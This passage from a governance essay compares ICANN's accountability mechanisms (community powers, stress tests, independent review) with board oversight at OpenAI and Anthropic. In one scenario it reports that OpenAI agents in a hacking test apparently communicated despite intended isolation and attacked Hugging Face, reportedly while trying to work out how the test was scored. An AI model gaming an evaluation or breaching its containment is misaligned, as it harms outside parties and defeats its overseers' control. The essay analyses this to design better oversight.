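ICANN's general counsel refused about a month later, saying that the right of inspection covered only financial records and board minutes, and that neither contained anything about the sale. He invited the registries to send a narrower request. Domain Incite concluded that the right was in many ways weaker than ICANN's ordinary disclosure policy, which anyone can use. ICANN may also make a group sign a nondisclosure agreement or require the group's representative to read the documents in Los Angeles.

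Even with the records, the registries could not have asked the community to vote on the sale, because approving a change in who runs a domain is not on the list. The community could have requested reconsideration, started an independent review or removed directors, but each would have needed other groups to join.

Xavier Becerra, then California's attorney general, was in a stronger position because his office supervises charities in the state, including ICANN. He asked ICANN for documents in January 2020, and on 15 April he urged it to reject the sale. ICANN's board refused consent on 30 April, partly because it said the sale would turn a nonprofit into a for-profit company with $360 million of debt.

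Becerra's letter may not have decided the matter, since the board also faced months of public criticism. But Becerra, a state official whose authority had nothing to do with the transition, was the only outsider with both the right and the means to investigate. The community's own right to information failed the first time it was tested, and without information the community would struggle to know when to use its other powers.

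### Are unused powers working?

Drazek, Carter and colleagues, seven people who had taken part in the transition, published a favourable retrospective in 2022. They found that the reforms appeared to be working as intended, and took it as a good sign that the community had not been worried enough to use any of its powers. The community had used its approval power in 2017, but it had not used its powers to overrule or remove the board. Drazek and colleagues thought the existence of those powers had encouraged the board, the staff and the community to deal with one another constructively.

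Their judgement deserves some weight because they knew the system well, but they were assessing their own work. Their evidence that ICANN had performed well under pressure included the replacement of the root's cryptographic key and the surge in Internet use during the pandemic. These events tested ICANN's operations but did not require anyone to restrain the board.

A power may go unused because it is unusable, rather than because it deters bad decisions. BTW Media argues that the lack of recalls and rejected budgets fits either explanation, since nobody can observe the bad decisions a board chose not to make. A board might drop a proposal after a quiet warning from one group, and no petition would be recorded.

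The disputes over the reviews and .org, though, provide some evidence that the community's powers do not deter the board in ordinary cases. After ALAC's first petition in 2025, the board knew that one of the five groups strongly opposed the delays, but it still approved a longer suspension a year later. In the .org case, ICANN refused the registries' request even though the registries had openly mentioned the community's powers. The board probably considers those powers before doing something outrageous, such as trying to sell ICANN's assets for private gain, because four groups might then agree within weeks to use them. It has much less to fear from a decision that only one group opposes.

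BTW Media suggests holding a public hearing, without a vote, before a petition needs a second supporter. This would not make it any easier to remove a board. It seems sensible because groups with no settled opinion would hear the argument before deciding whether to support the petition, and the board would have to answer in public even if the petition later failed. Avri Doria, who had taken part in several failed appeals to the community, said at the Seville forum that she was still glad the mechanisms existed, and she might value them more if appeals like hers at least got a hearing.

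### Who chooses the directors at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI and Anthropic have each given an outside body the power to choose directors, so that ordinary shareholders cannot simply vote the mission away.

At OpenAI, this body is the OpenAI Foundation. It holds special Class N shares that give it almost complete control over who sits on the company's board, according to *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, a commentary by Bracy (2026) with Orson Aguilar. The Foundation's 26% financial stake is in separate, common shares, so it could sell the whole stake and still choose the directors.

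Bracy and Aguilar, who belong to a coalition critical of OpenAI, present this as a risk investors should know about, but it could help the mission. The Foundation owns a stake worth well over $100 billion, so it gains whenever the share price rises. If it sold the stake and kept the Class N shares, it would have less reason to put the share price ahead of safety.

The overlap between the two boards is a more serious weakness. Nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board, including the finance executives David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July 2026. If the Foundation decided by simple majority, it would need six votes to replace company directors who neglected the mission. Only two of its directors have no seat on the company's board, so at least four people would have to vote to remove themselves or their colleagues.

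Some directors also have outside investments that could create conflicts of interest. *OpenAI Report Card* cites court evidence that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Adam D'Angelo, another director, held shares in the chip company Cerebras when OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with it. The critics call this self-dealing. Whether or not that is fair, separate overseers could examine such a contract more convincingly than the directors' colleagues could.

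ICANN bars anyone who represents a group in the Empowered Community's administration from sitting on its board at the same time. OpenAI has no such rule, but the Foundation could adopt a similar one for most of its directors without redesigning the shares.

Anthropic's equivalent is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which it announced in September 2023. Under the design, five trustees with no financial interest in the company would hold a special class of shares, Class T, with the right to elect and remove some of Anthropic's directors. The number of directors they could elect would grow in stages to a majority of the board. The trustees chose their first director, Jay Kreps, in 2024, and chose Reed Hastings a year later.

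This arrangement separates the overseers from the overseen much better than OpenAI's does. But the trustees elect their own successors, so they do not have to answer to any outside group, whereas each group in the Empowered Community has members who can complain or choose someone else. Anthropic said that the company and certain large, long-term shareholders could enforce the trust agreement, but the public, which the trust exists to benefit, did not receive that right.

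The trust is also limited because a large enough supermajority of shareholders can change it and its powers without the trustees' consent. The required majority rises as the trustees gain more seats, but Anthropic's announcement did not give the percentages. A share offering could change who holds those votes, and new shareholders might be less patient than people who invested because of the mission. Anthropic could protect the trust by giving new shares few or no votes on changes to it. But this would concentrate the power to change the trust among existing shareholders, so buyers and the public would need to know who they are and how many of them would have to agree.

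### Five days in November 2023

On 17 November 2023, four of the six directors of OpenAI's nonprofit dismissed Altman. Their right to do so was undisputed, because the nonprofit controlled the company and no shareholder could overrule its board. In a short public statement, they said he had not been "consistently candid" with them, but gave almost no examples.

Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, learned of Altman's dismissal only shortly before the public did. Over the weekend, investors and senior staff pressed for his return, and Microsoft then offered to hire him and any employees who wanted to follow. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned, including Ilya Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal as a director. Many employees also expected to sell shares soon, in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion and might have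 collapsed without Altman.

Late on 21 November, OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Of the four directors who had dismissed him, only D'Angelo stayed on the board. A law firm that later reviewed the events found that the directors had acted within their discretion, but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal.

The directors lost because they could not run OpenAI without people who were free to leave. They had no permanent successor ready, and the interim chief executive they appointed on the first day wanted Altman back. Their vague explanation gave employees little reason to accept the damage to their work and savings. If the directors had shared their evidence with senior staff and reached an understanding with Microsoft beforehand, they might have kept control, although Altman would have had time to organise against them.

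ICANN's recall procedure would have forced them to prepare better. The Empowered Community has to give its reasons, defend them at a forum and name interim directors before it can remove anyone. But this takes about 70 days, far too slow if a company were about to release a dangerous model. The community also has an easier task, because it can remove part-time directors but not the president, who manages ICANN's staff, and no rival company is likely to hire the whole staff over a weekend.

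For a mission-bound developer, smaller powers may therefore be more useful than the power to dismiss the chief executive. OpenAI's safety committee has formally asked for delays to two models, apparently without provoking a revolt, because a delay harms employees and investors much less than losing their leader would. The overseers still need the power of dismissal in case the company ignores the smaller ones. To make it credible, they could agree each year on who would serve as interim chief executive, keep enough money for independent lawyers, and arrange for the main suppliers of computing power to continue service through a change of leadership.

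### Who could hold such powers over an AI institution

ICANN's designers could give powers to five groups that already had members, officers and voting procedures. For AI, somebody would first have to create or choose the groups, and that choice would largely determine how effective the powers were.

An AI oversight body could have five groups modelled on ICANN's: developers, independent researchers, business customers, governments and public-interest organisations. Removing its board would take the votes of four groups. If the board became too lenient, the developers would have a strong reason to protect it. The board would then survive if just one other group abstained, and business customers who wanted the newest models quickly might well do so.

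Developers should therefore be able to give their views in such a community but not vote on removing the board or cutting its budget. ICANN applies a narrower version of this rule: in some disputes over the governments' own advice, the governments lose their vote, and the other four groups can decide by three votes. Developers would still need protection from an unfair evaluator, but an appeals panel could provide it without giving them control over the evaluator's directors.

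The remaining groups would also need money for staff. Volunteers can read an ICANN budget in three weeks, but they could hardly judge in that time whether an evaluator had missed a dangerous capability. A small permanent office could study the evidence and explain it to all four groups if it had a right to see confidential test results. The refusal over .org shows the risk of leaving that right vague. The right should cover named kinds of records, such as test reports and complaints from staff, and somebody other than the oversight body should settle disputes about access.

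A mission-bound developer probably needs a smaller and faster group of overseers than this. A trust like Anthropic's could be the right size, and outside organisations could choose some of its trustees. For instance, a university association, a consumer organisation and a body of safety researchers might each appoint one for a fixed term. These trustees would have their own loyalties, and a company could fairly complain that they did not understand its business. But they would be harder to co-opt than trustees who choose one another.

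An attorney general already has lawyers and the power to investigate, but also has elections to win and many other charities to supervise. The office is therefore better suited to intervening as a last resort than to choosing directors every year.

### A fixed list when the work keeps changing

A fixed list suits ICANN because the registries change slowly and everyone can see in advance which decisions matter most. The board knows where its authority ends, and the community cannot gradually take over running the organisation. A court can also enforce a precise power much more easily than a general duty to listen.

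The .org case shows the weakness of a fixed list, even at ICANN. The list's designers had thought about a sale of ICANN's own assets but gave the community no direct say over the sale of one of the largest domains. Such gaps would appear much faster in AI. A few years ago, someone listing an AI developer's important decisions might have thought only of releasing models to the public. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from an internal test, so a power only to block releases would have come too late to prevent the attack.

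Powers that do not depend on the technology are the most likely to stay useful. Companies will still have directors, budgets, records and rules when the models have changed, so overseers can safely have fixed powers to remove directors, protect the safety budget, inspect records and refuse changes to the rules. Powers over technical decisions need wider wording. For example, overseers who give written reasons might be able to pause, for up to 30 days, any training, testing or release that could cause serious harm outside the company. A developer would worry about abuse of such a broad power, but the time limit would reduce the damage.

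Someone must also be able to update the list. The Empowered Community can block changes to its own powers, but it cannot propose new ones, because only the board can initiate a bylaw amendment. This limit was tolerable for an institution whose work was stable. An AI institution should let its overseers propose additions, require the board to answer within a fixed time, and have an independent panel decide if the two sides cannot agree. Otherwise the board could leave the overseers' powers as written while important decisions came to be made where those powers don't apply.

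## Testing the design against imagined failures

CCWG-Accountability could not test the community's new powers before the handover by actually bankrupting ICANN or recalling its board, so it ran stress tests on its draft rules instead. The term comes from finance, where examiners check whether a bank would survive a hypothetical recession.

In *Ensuring the Security, Stability, Resilience, and Freedom of the Global Internet*, DelBianco (2014) proposed the method to Congress less than three weeks after NTIA announced the transition. DelBianco, who ran NetChoice, a trade association of online businesses, thought that people designing new rules needed more than NTIA's four general conditions. Driving safely in winter is a good principle, he explained, but a driver also has to know what to do when the car spins sideways.

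### How a test worked

The group took each test through the same steps:

1. Write a scenario that is plausible, even if it is unlikely.
2. State the consequences for ICANN and the people who depend on it.
3. Ask whether ICANN's existing rules would let the community challenge what ICANN did.
4. Ask the same about the proposed rules.
5. If the answer is still no, change the proposal.

CCWG-Accountability's *Annex 15* (2016) contains all 37 tests. The first 26 fall into five categories. The other 11 came later, from public comments, NTIA, ICANN's board and the group's own discussions.

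| Category | Tests | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Financial crisis or insolvency | 5 | A new technology competes with domain names, and ICANN's income collapses |
| Failure to meet operational expectations | 5 | ICANN adds a top-level domain despite warnings from security experts |
| Legal or legislative action | 4 | A new law makes some of ICANN's rules unlawful |
| Failure of accountability | 9 | A new chief executive expands ICANN's mission, and the board agrees |
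| Failure of accountability to outsiders | 3 | ICANN closes its legal presence in a country where people are suing it |
| Added later | 11 | A group's representative votes against the group's instructions |

The fifth step led to changes in the design. While working through the tests, the group noticed that the community could challenge a board decision but could do nothing if the board never made one. CCWG-Accountability's July 2015 draft, *Stress Tests*, therefore called for a bylaw requiring the board to respond to formal advice from any advisory committee. The group also tested what would happen if ICANN cancelled its 2009 agreement with NTIA on 120 days' notice, and as a result had the agreement's main promises copied into the bylaws.

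The group also published a test that its design failed. In Test 21, a hypothetical government demanded that ICANN give its country's domain to a new operator without the current operator's consent. Neither the old rules nor the new ones gave the community an adequate way to challenge ICANN's response. The group left the problem to the country domain organisation, which was already working on a policy.

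### A collapse in income

In four of the five financial tests, ICANN's income falls so far that it may be unable to operate. The cause could be a slump in domain sales, a general recession, a lawsuit over a contract or a competing technology.

Under the old rules, ICANN could draw on its reserve fund, raise its fees or cut its spending. The community could comment on the budget but not block it. The new rules would let the community reject a budget that raised fees, or take a financial decision to independent review. The group concluded that the old rules were adequate unless the loss was extreme and prolonged, in which case even the new rules might not be enough.

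Neither of the new powers brings in any money. If the community rejected a fee increase, it would protect domain name owners from paying for ICANN's mistakes, but ICANN might run out of money sooner. The group acknowledged in the July 2015 draft that no accountability rules could eliminate the risk of a financial crisis or a cyberattack, so it tested whether the community could hold the board responsible for how it prepared and reacted.

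DelBianco had originally asked how the IANA functions would continue if an insolvent ICANN could no longer keep qualified staff. The financial tests do not address this. The arrangements for replacing the operator partly address it, but they are slow and depend on ICANN to run the process.

The group had similar doubts after all five financial tests and three of the four legal ones. It was much more confident about failures that began with ICANN's own board, because the community could remove the directors.

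### A captured committee

In June 2015 NTIA asked for a test of what would happen if a few people took over one of ICANN's groups from the inside. In the resulting scenario, Test 33, these people pack a working group or get their own candidates elected as officers. The captured group then sends ICANN's board advice that the group's other members oppose.

The old rules required periodic reviews of each group and let a group amend its own charter, but people who had captured a group would be unlikely to vote for an amendment that removed them. Under the new rules, if the board followed the captured group's advice, the members who had lost control could take the board's decision to independent review. They could argue that the decision broke a bylaw requiring ICANN to make policy openly, transparently and from the bottom up.

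The group judged this adequate, provided that the board and the review panel read the bylaw as covering how a group reached its decision. That is a large assumption about how other people would interpret the design years later. A panel could reasonably reply that its job is to judge the board, and that the board had followed the advice in good faith.

### Stress Test 18

The most contentious test concerned governments. If ICANN's board declined to follow the GAC's advice, it had to explain why and try in good faith to find "a mutually acceptable solution". No other advisory committee had this privilege. The GAC gave formal advice only when no member objected, but it could change this practice, and the board would still have to negotiate over any advice it gave.

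CCWG-Accountability's *Require Consultation and Mutually Acceptable Solution for GAC Advice* gives two reasons for the test. Some governments had said they wanted to stop deciding by consensus, and a simple majority of the GAC could make the change. DelBianco had pointed out that only 61 governments attended the March 2014 meeting in Singapore, so 31 would have been a majority. He also imagined such a majority advising ICANN to suspend a domain called .corrupt because it refused to remove criticism of governments. He feared censorship would move from national networks to the root zone, where it would affect everyone.

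Kleinwächter mocked the idea in *Black Helicopters for the DNS* (CircleID, 2014). He argued that the GAC could abandon its consensus rule only by consensus. Nine of the 16 voting directors would then have to accept its advice, although companies, engineers and users had chosen most of them. Even if Verisign complied, the other root server operators might refuse to publish the altered root zone file.

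DelBianco replied below the article that the first step was wrong, because the GAC's own rules let a simple majority of the members present amend them. Another reader, William J. Drake, answered that the rules also required 60 days of consultation and a vote at the next meeting. To be caught by surprise, governments that wanted to keep consensus would have to miss two meetings in a row without noticing what was happening. Drake's answer rules out a surprise change, but a majority that wanted the change could still make it openly.

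In February 2015 the group proposed that the board should have to negotiate only over advice that had consensus, and that the bylaws should define consensus. In March NTIA told the group that the transition could not go ahead until the group had dealt with this test. The group soon dropped the definition so that governments could choose their own, according to CCWG-Accountability's *Stress Test 18* (2015). The group reasoned that the board should negotiate with governments when they agreed with one another, but should not have to settle disputes between them.

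ICANN's *revised text for Stress Test 18* recorded that Argentina, Brazil and France still opposed the change. France and Portugal ended up on the same side as Brazil and Nigeria, so the dispute was more complicated than another contest between North and South, as Intellectual Property Watch's *Governments Role in Management of Internet in Question at ICANN Meeting* (2015) described it when ICANN met in Dublin that October. In Dublin, the GAC agreed on a request of its own to keep its freedom to define consensus and to require a two-thirds board vote to reject its advice.

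Several proposals followed, which CCWG-Accountability's *Annex 11* (2016) sets out. On a board with 16 votes, the main ones compare as follows:

| Proposal | GAC advice it covered | Directors needed to reject the advice |
|---|---|---|
| The old bylaw | Any advice | 9 |
| Brazil | Advice with consensus, as the GAC defined it | 11 |
| Denmark and other European governments | Advice with no objections | 11 |
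| | Advice with objections from a very small minority | 9 |
| The final bylaw | Advice with no objections | 10 |

A draft in late November combined a strict definition of consensus with the two-thirds vote. It failed to win agreement, and in February 2016 the group lowered the threshold to 60%. Under the compromise, the governments also could no longer vote in the Empowered Community when the other groups challenged a decision based on the GAC's consensus advice.

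The final bylaw requires the board to negotiate over GAC advice only if no government formally opposed it. The board must still consider other advice and explain any decision not to follow it. The GAC may set its own rules for objections. For example, it could stop a single country from repeating an objection that no one else supports.

The compromise angered people on both sides. In *Minority Opinion*, Cavalli (2016) wrote on behalf of 16 governments that "winner takes all" would describe it better than "compromise". The governments objected that a single government could now stop all the others from giving the stronger form of advice, while other groups in ICANN could decide by majority. They added that NTIA's original conditions had not included this test and that the limit on their vote had appeared only at the end.

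Gross (2016), in *ICANN Accountability Proposal Enhances Power of Governments Over Internet, Risks IANA Transition*, argued the opposite, that governments had gained far too much power. She was a member of CCWG-Accountability and the director of the civil liberties organisation IP Justice. Governments had previously only given advice, but now they would also have a vote in the Empowered Community, and the board would find their advice harder to reject. In 2014 the community had opposed a higher threshold for rejecting that advice, and Gross believed that a few government representatives had exploited everyone else's hurry to finish the transition.

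The months of argument over the threshold were about one director's vote, since 60% of the board is 10 votes and two-thirds is 11. The definition of consensus matters much more, because it gives any government, including the United States, a lasting way to stop the others from forcing the board to negotiate. The 16 governments were right that this weakened a determined majority, but the test was about exactly such a majority forcing its advice on the board. Gross was right that unanimous governments gained something, but the board needs only one more vote than before to reject their advice, and governments are seldom unanimous about anything controversial.

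### The tests and the decade after them

The GAC has not switched to majority voting for its advice. The bylaw removed most of the benefit of switching, so this outcome fits DelBianco's view that the bylaw was worth having. It fits equally well with Drake's view that the GAC was never likely to switch.

In 2017, governments discussed how the GAC should decide its position in the Empowered Community, and one suggestion was a simple majority, according to Digital Watch's *GAC sessions on the implementation of new bylaws*. The argument was that the consensus rule did not apply because a position in the Empowered Community is not advice. The group had spent a year protecting the board from majority advice but had put no similar limit on how governments decided to use their new vote.

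Some of the scenarios came fairly close to later events. In Test 4, a new law made some of ICANN's rules for domains unlawful. The EU's privacy law did this in 2018, because ICANN had required companies to publish the names and contact details of people who registered domains. In the scenario, the community could respond by writing new policy. The real community did so, but only after ICANN's board had issued temporary rules.

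DelBianco had also imagined Russia annexing the rest of Ukraine and asking ICANN to redirect Ukraine's domain. In 2022, Ukraine instead asked ICANN to remove Russia's domains, and ICANN refused. The scenario involved the same countries and the same kind of pressure, which is about as close as anyone can expect from a method that isn't meant to forecast.

The test about the 2009 agreement shows a more serious weakness. The group judged the periodic reviews safe in the bylaws because the community could veto any change that weakened them. But in 2026 the board gave itself the power to suspend the reviews, and no one else supported ALAC's petition against the change. The group had checked that the community would have the power to object, but not whether four other groups of busy volunteers would care enough to use it.

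The group focused more on overuse of the new powers than on underuse. Test 13 covered the risk of people paralysing ICANN with constant challenges, which the group relied on high thresholds to prevent. None of the 37 tests covered a justified complaint that failed for lack of a second supporter, or a sale like that of .org.

CCWG-Accountability deliberately assigned no probabilities to its scenarios, arguing that the community either has a remedy or does not, however likely the problem is. That is true, but volunteers have limited time, and somebody has to decide which remedies are worth a year of negotiation. Without even a rough ranking, the scenarios with the most powerful sponsors tend to get the most attention. NTIA treated Test 18 as essential, so the group worked on it until it had an answer, while Test 21 went to another organisation.

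The scenarios also reflected who wrote them. The first ones came from the head of a business association, who was speaking to a Congress worried about foreign governments. When the group tested whether outside interests could capture ICANN, it discussed only governments by name. The 16 governments argued that reducing their involvement would make ICANN more exposed to capture by companies, and the domain industry, which collects ICANN's income and signs contracts with it, surely deserved its own test. The group invited the public to run further tests, and some of the 11 additions came from outside, but the group still judged reforms it had designed itself.

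### Worked example: four tests for an invented AI evaluator

The following example applies the same steps to a hypothetical AI oversight body, the Institute. It is an independent nonprofit that tests advanced AI models before release, with the voluntary cooperation of four developers. It also reports each year on whether the developers have followed their own safety policies.

The Institute has a budget of $50 million a year, of which $30 million comes from a government grant, $15 million from fees paid by the developers and $5 million from donors. It has a reserve of $12.5 million. A community of researchers, business customers and public-interest groups can reject its budget and remove its directors, much as the Empowered Community can at ICANN.

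### Scenario 1: the largest funder leaves

A new minister ends the government grant with 60 days' notice. The Institute then spends $2.5 million a month more than it receives, so its reserve lasts five months. The developers' share of its income rises from 30% to 75%, which makes the Institute dependent on them even though they did nothing to cause this.

The existing rules let the community reject the next budget, but rejecting it does not replace the grant. ICANN's financial tests had the same gap.

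A 40% cap on the developers' share of the Institute's income would keep it independent but leave it hardly able to test anything. With $5 million from donors, it could accept only $3.3 million in fees. Its total income would be $8.3 million a year, a sixth of its old budget.

A longer notice period would help more. If the grant agreement ran for five years and required 12 months' notice, the Institute would have about 17 months to find another funder, counting the reserve. It could also decide in advance which tests to keep if it had to shrink, so that the developers still paying would not make that choice. Even together, these changes would not be adequate if no new funder appeared. The design would pass only if the Institute had a source of income that a minister could not cancel, such as a levy set by law.

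### Scenario 2: a developer weakens its own commitments

A developer has promised to stop work on a model if the model lacks adequate safeguards, but then rewrites the promise. Because the Institute checks developers against their current policies, it finds in its next annual report that the developer has complied in full.

Anthropic made such a change on 24 February 2026, when version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy took effect. The policy had included a pledge to pause development if Anthropic's safeguards were inadequate. Version 3.0 dropped the pledge, and Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The new version relies instead on Frontier Safety Roadmaps, which set goals for safety work, and Risk Reports, which assess the dangers of the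 company's models.

Anthropic reasoned that if one careful developer paused while others carried on, the less careful ones would set the pace and the world might be less safe. It also thought a single company could not build some of the strongest safeguards without help from governments or the rest of the industry.

These reasons deserve to be taken seriously, and an institution that forbade every change would discourage developers from promising much. But competition was no surprise in 2026, and a pledge that the company can withdraw when competition makes it hard to keep gives the public little protection when it is most needed.

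The Institute could keep a dated copy of every policy and ask each developer to give 60 days' notice of any change, with reasons. For a year after the change, it could report whether the developer met the old policy as well as the new one. Readers would know if a developer had kept its current promises but would have broken its earlier ones. Customers and governments could decide whether to accept the developer's reasons for the change.

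These rules would reveal that a developer had weakened a commitment but could not prevent it from doing so. CCWG-Accountability moved ICANN's 2009 promises into the bylaws. Similarly, an AI developer could put its most important commitments into a contract with a large customer, or a legislature could make them conditions of a licence. The contract or licence should state when the developer may change them, for example if an independent panel finds that a rival has released a comparable model without similar safeguards. That would meet part of Anthropic's objection without letting Anthropic decide when the exception applies.

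### Scenario 3: evaluators depend on the firms they judge

An Institute team finds that a developer's safeguards are easy to defeat. The developer disputes the result and mentions that it is reconsidering its voluntary agreement for next year. Two members of the team have applied for jobs at the developer. The final report calls the safeguards "promising, with room for improvement".

Nobody has broken a rule. The team has declared its conflicts of interest, and the directors have approved the report. The community could remove the directors, but it has no reason to because it has not seen the first draft. This resembles the captured committee in Test 33, where only the people who had caused the problem could correct it.

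Taking control over appointment and pay away from the developers would remove the most obvious pressure. The Institute would need other protections for the report itself:

- It could store each draft where the authors cannot alter it, and let an outside reviewer compare a random sample with the final versions.
- It could bar people from testing a company while they are applying to it, and for a year after they leave it.
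- It could have a second evaluator repeat one test in ten, chosen after the first team has finished.

The rule about jobs would make hiring harder, because many of the people who understand advanced models work for the developers or hope to. The Institute might have to pay more or accept less experienced staff.

The repeated tests would be the most useful of these changes because they could detect a problem that the drafts would not show. Suppose the second evaluator finds a larger number of serious faults than the first in 12 of 15 repeated tests. If the two were equally strict, and so equally likely to find more faults in any test, the second would find more in at least 12 tests by chance less than 2% of the time. The community would then have grounds for an inquiry, though it would still have to rule out harmless explanations, such as the second evaluator having had more time.

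The revised rules would be adequate against open pressure but less reliable against evaluators who softened their judgement from the start, especially if the second evaluator hoped for work from the same companies.

### Scenario 4: capabilities outrun the tests

The Institute wrote its tests for last year's models. A new model behaves in ways the tests were not built to measure or the test environment was not built to contain.

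OpenAI's test of hacking ability in July 2026 went wrong in this way and led to the attack on Hugging Face. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI did not establish until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. METR investigated and reported in August that agents had been exchanging messages even though their designers had meant to isolate them from one another. METR thought the attack was mainly an attempt to work out how the test was scored.

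The model got an unexpectedly high score, but the test itself also harmed an outsider. The agents' messages to one another make the results doubtful too, since testing agents separately may be a poor way to measure what a large group of them can do together.

Under the Institute's existing rules, a team that noticed something odd would report it to a director, who would ask the developer whether to stop. The community's powers would be useless in the meantime, because even the quickest of them takes weeks. The Institute could make four changes:

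- A separate team checks the test environment before each test and tries to break out of it.
- Whoever is on duty can stop a test at once, without permission from the developer or a director.
- The Institute publishes an address where outsiders can report suspicious activity, and someone answers it at any hour.
- If a model scores near the top of a test, the Institute reports that the test could not find the model's limit. It does not treat the result as a pass.

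On paper, these rules would be enough to stop a test that had gone wrong. But OpenAI's staff had linked suspicious activity to the test two weeks before the attack and advised against stopping it, so a right to intervene would have helped only if somebody was willing to use it. The Institute would learn more from an unannounced drill, in which a few staff produce false signs of an escape and see how long the duty team takes to shut the test down. CCWG-Accountability could hardly have run a practice recall of ICANN's board, but an evaluator can stop a test with little disruption.

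The Institute could not work out from the rules which new capability to expect next. It would need rough probabilities, because it could not write and run tests for everything its staff could imagine. It could ask several groups, including developers, security researchers and companies that might become accidental targets, to rank the dangers separately, and then compare their lists.

The Institute would also need to repeat the exercise for each new generation of models. CCWG-Accountability could write most of its scenarios within about a year and leave them unchanged, because a registry entry in 2026 is much like one in 2016. An evaluator writing scenarios in early 2026 would probably have considered a dangerous model that passed its tests, but might easily have missed a test that attacked another company.

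## Independent review that binds the board

In several of its stress tests, CCWG-Accountability relied on the same remedy, which was to challenge ICANN's decision through the Independent Review Process (IRP). Arbitrators from outside ICANN decide whether ICANN broke its articles of incorporation or bylaws. A single injured company can start a case without first persuading four community groups.

Claimants have won several of these cases, but most of them never got the domain or contract they wanted. When a panel rules that ICANN's board decided badly, the board usually decides the matter again.

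### From complaint to ruling

ICANN's *Section 4.3. Independent Review Process for Covered Actions* contains the rules the board adopted in May 2016. Any person, company or group can bring a claim over something the board, a director, an officer or a staff member did or failed to do, provided the claimant suffered harm "directly and causally connected" to the alleged violation. The Empowered Community counts as harmed by every violation, so it never has to prove harm.

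The process leaves out most of the IANA functions. Panels do not hear disputes about IP addresses, protocol parameters or who should run a country's domain. A customer of the names service can bring a complaint about PTI, but only after mediation has failed.

A case can go through seven steps:

1. **Talks.** The two sides can try to settle first. This is voluntary, but a claimant who does not take part in good faith and then loses must pay ICANN's legal fees.
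2. **Choosing the panel.** Each side picks one arbitrator from a standing panel of at least seven, and those two pick the third.
3. **A freeze.** The claimant can ask an emergency arbitrator to put ICANN's decision on hold. It must show a harm that no later ruling could repair, raise at least serious questions about the merits, and stand to suffer decidedly more than ICANN would.
4. **Examination.** The panel establishes the facts for itself and can consult technical experts at ICANN's expense. If the dispute is about the directors' judgement of ICANN's interests, the panel may not replace a reasonable decision with its own.
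5. **Ruling.** The panel decides by majority and gives written reasons. It should finish within six months of the claim, but nobody can bring a new claim because it is late.
6. **Appeal.** The loser has 60 days to appeal to the whole standing panel, subject to the procedural rules.
7. **Enforcement.** The board announces whether it will comply. If it refuses, the claimant can go to court, which is supposed to enforce the ruling without examining the facts or the law again.

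ICANN pays the arbitrators, and each side normally pays its own lawyers. If the Empowered Community brings the case, ICANN pays all the costs and must comply with a ruling against it within 30 days.

The fifth step limits the whole process. A panel can declare that ICANN broke its rules, but the bylaws give the panel no express power to award a domain, rewrite a contract or grant damages. Its ruling on whether ICANN broke the rules is final, but the board still decides how to respond.

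### What changed in 2016

The older process covered only the board's actions, as ICANN's comparison of the old and new texts shows. The board also had more room to argue about a ruling. In 2017, for example, it ordered a study of whether it could accept some parts of a ruling and reject others. Under the new rules, ICANN agrees in advance to treat every ruling as binding.

CCWG-Accountability's *Supplemental Final Proposal on Work Stream 1 Recommendations* (2016) justifies the change on the grounds that, once NTIA's oversight ended, the community would need its own way to enforce decisions even if the board objected.

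An old bylaw had also limited hearings to argument and required all evidence to be submitted in writing beforehand. The panel in the .africa case set this bylaw aside in April 2015, according to Domain Mondo's *IRP Panel in DCA Trust Case Overrules ICANN Bylaws Provision* (2015). The 2016 bylaws leave the form of hearings to separate procedural rules, which must guarantee a fair process.

CCWG-Accountability rewrote ICANN's mission statement at the same time. The new text lists what ICANN coordinates, and forbids it from acting outside that list or regulating the content that Internet services carry. If ICANN ordered DelBianco's imaginary domain .corrupt to delete an article about a government, a panel could compare the order with the text and find a violation. If the mission were instead to promote a better Internet, both sides could claim to be serving it, and the arbitrators would have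 to choose between two political opinions.

When claimants have won, it has usually been because ICANN broke its rules for making decisions, not because it exceeded its mission. Panels have found that directors failed to gather the facts, kept relevant material secret or did not exercise independent judgement. In the .persiangulf case, the panel described the board's decision-making as "virtually non-existent". The narrow mission may still have deterred ICANN from expanding, even though claimants have won less often on that ground.

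### Eight years without a standing panel

It took ICANN until February 2022 to choose the seven community representatives who would nominate the standing panel's members. Domain Incite reports that the board later approved 12 of their nominees and ruled a thirteenth ineligible without disclosing why. ICANN published the 12 names on 23 September 2024, almost eight years after the handover. Murphy (2024), in *ICANN names its Supreme Court judges*, counts one African among them. The others are North American or European, although the bylaws call for reasonable efforts to include every region.

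Cases continued during the delay because the bylaws let each side choose an arbitrator from elsewhere. But the losing side had no full standing panel to appeal to, and the arbitrators might know little about ICANN when they started. The ICDR, the arbitration centre that administers the cases, now expects the parties to choose from the standing panel.

Members serve for five years, and ICANN can remove them early only for serious misconduct such as corruption or fraud. It therefore cannot remove them for an unwelcome ruling. This protection is weaker because the board must confirm their appointment, though it cannot unreasonably refuse.

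ICANN hopes the standing panel will make cases faster and cheaper. The Dot Registry and .persiangulf cases each took about 22 months to reach a ruling, nearly four times the present target.

### What the winners got

Sophia Bekele founded DotConnectAfrica, which applied to run .africa. In CircleID, she argues that ICANN's accountability fails because even claimants who win get no meaningful remedy. She is a disappointed litigant, but readers can check much of what she says against ICANN's published resolutions and reports from the domain industry.

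| Dispute | Result of the case | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| .africa | An applicant won in 2015 | ICANN resumed evaluating its application, but it never got the domain |
| .inc, .llc and .llp | An applicant won in 2016, by two votes to one | ICANN paid costs and ordered a re-evaluation, and private auctions settled who got the domains |
| .persiangulf | An opponent of the domain won in 2016 | ICANN agreed to pay costs and refused the domain in 2018 |
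| .halal and .islam | The applicant won | ICANN agreed to pay costs and refused both domains in 2018 |
| .web | A losing bidder won in part in 2021 | The decision went back to ICANN |
| .gcc | The panel dismissed an applicant's case, as reported in 2025 | The two sides argued about costs |

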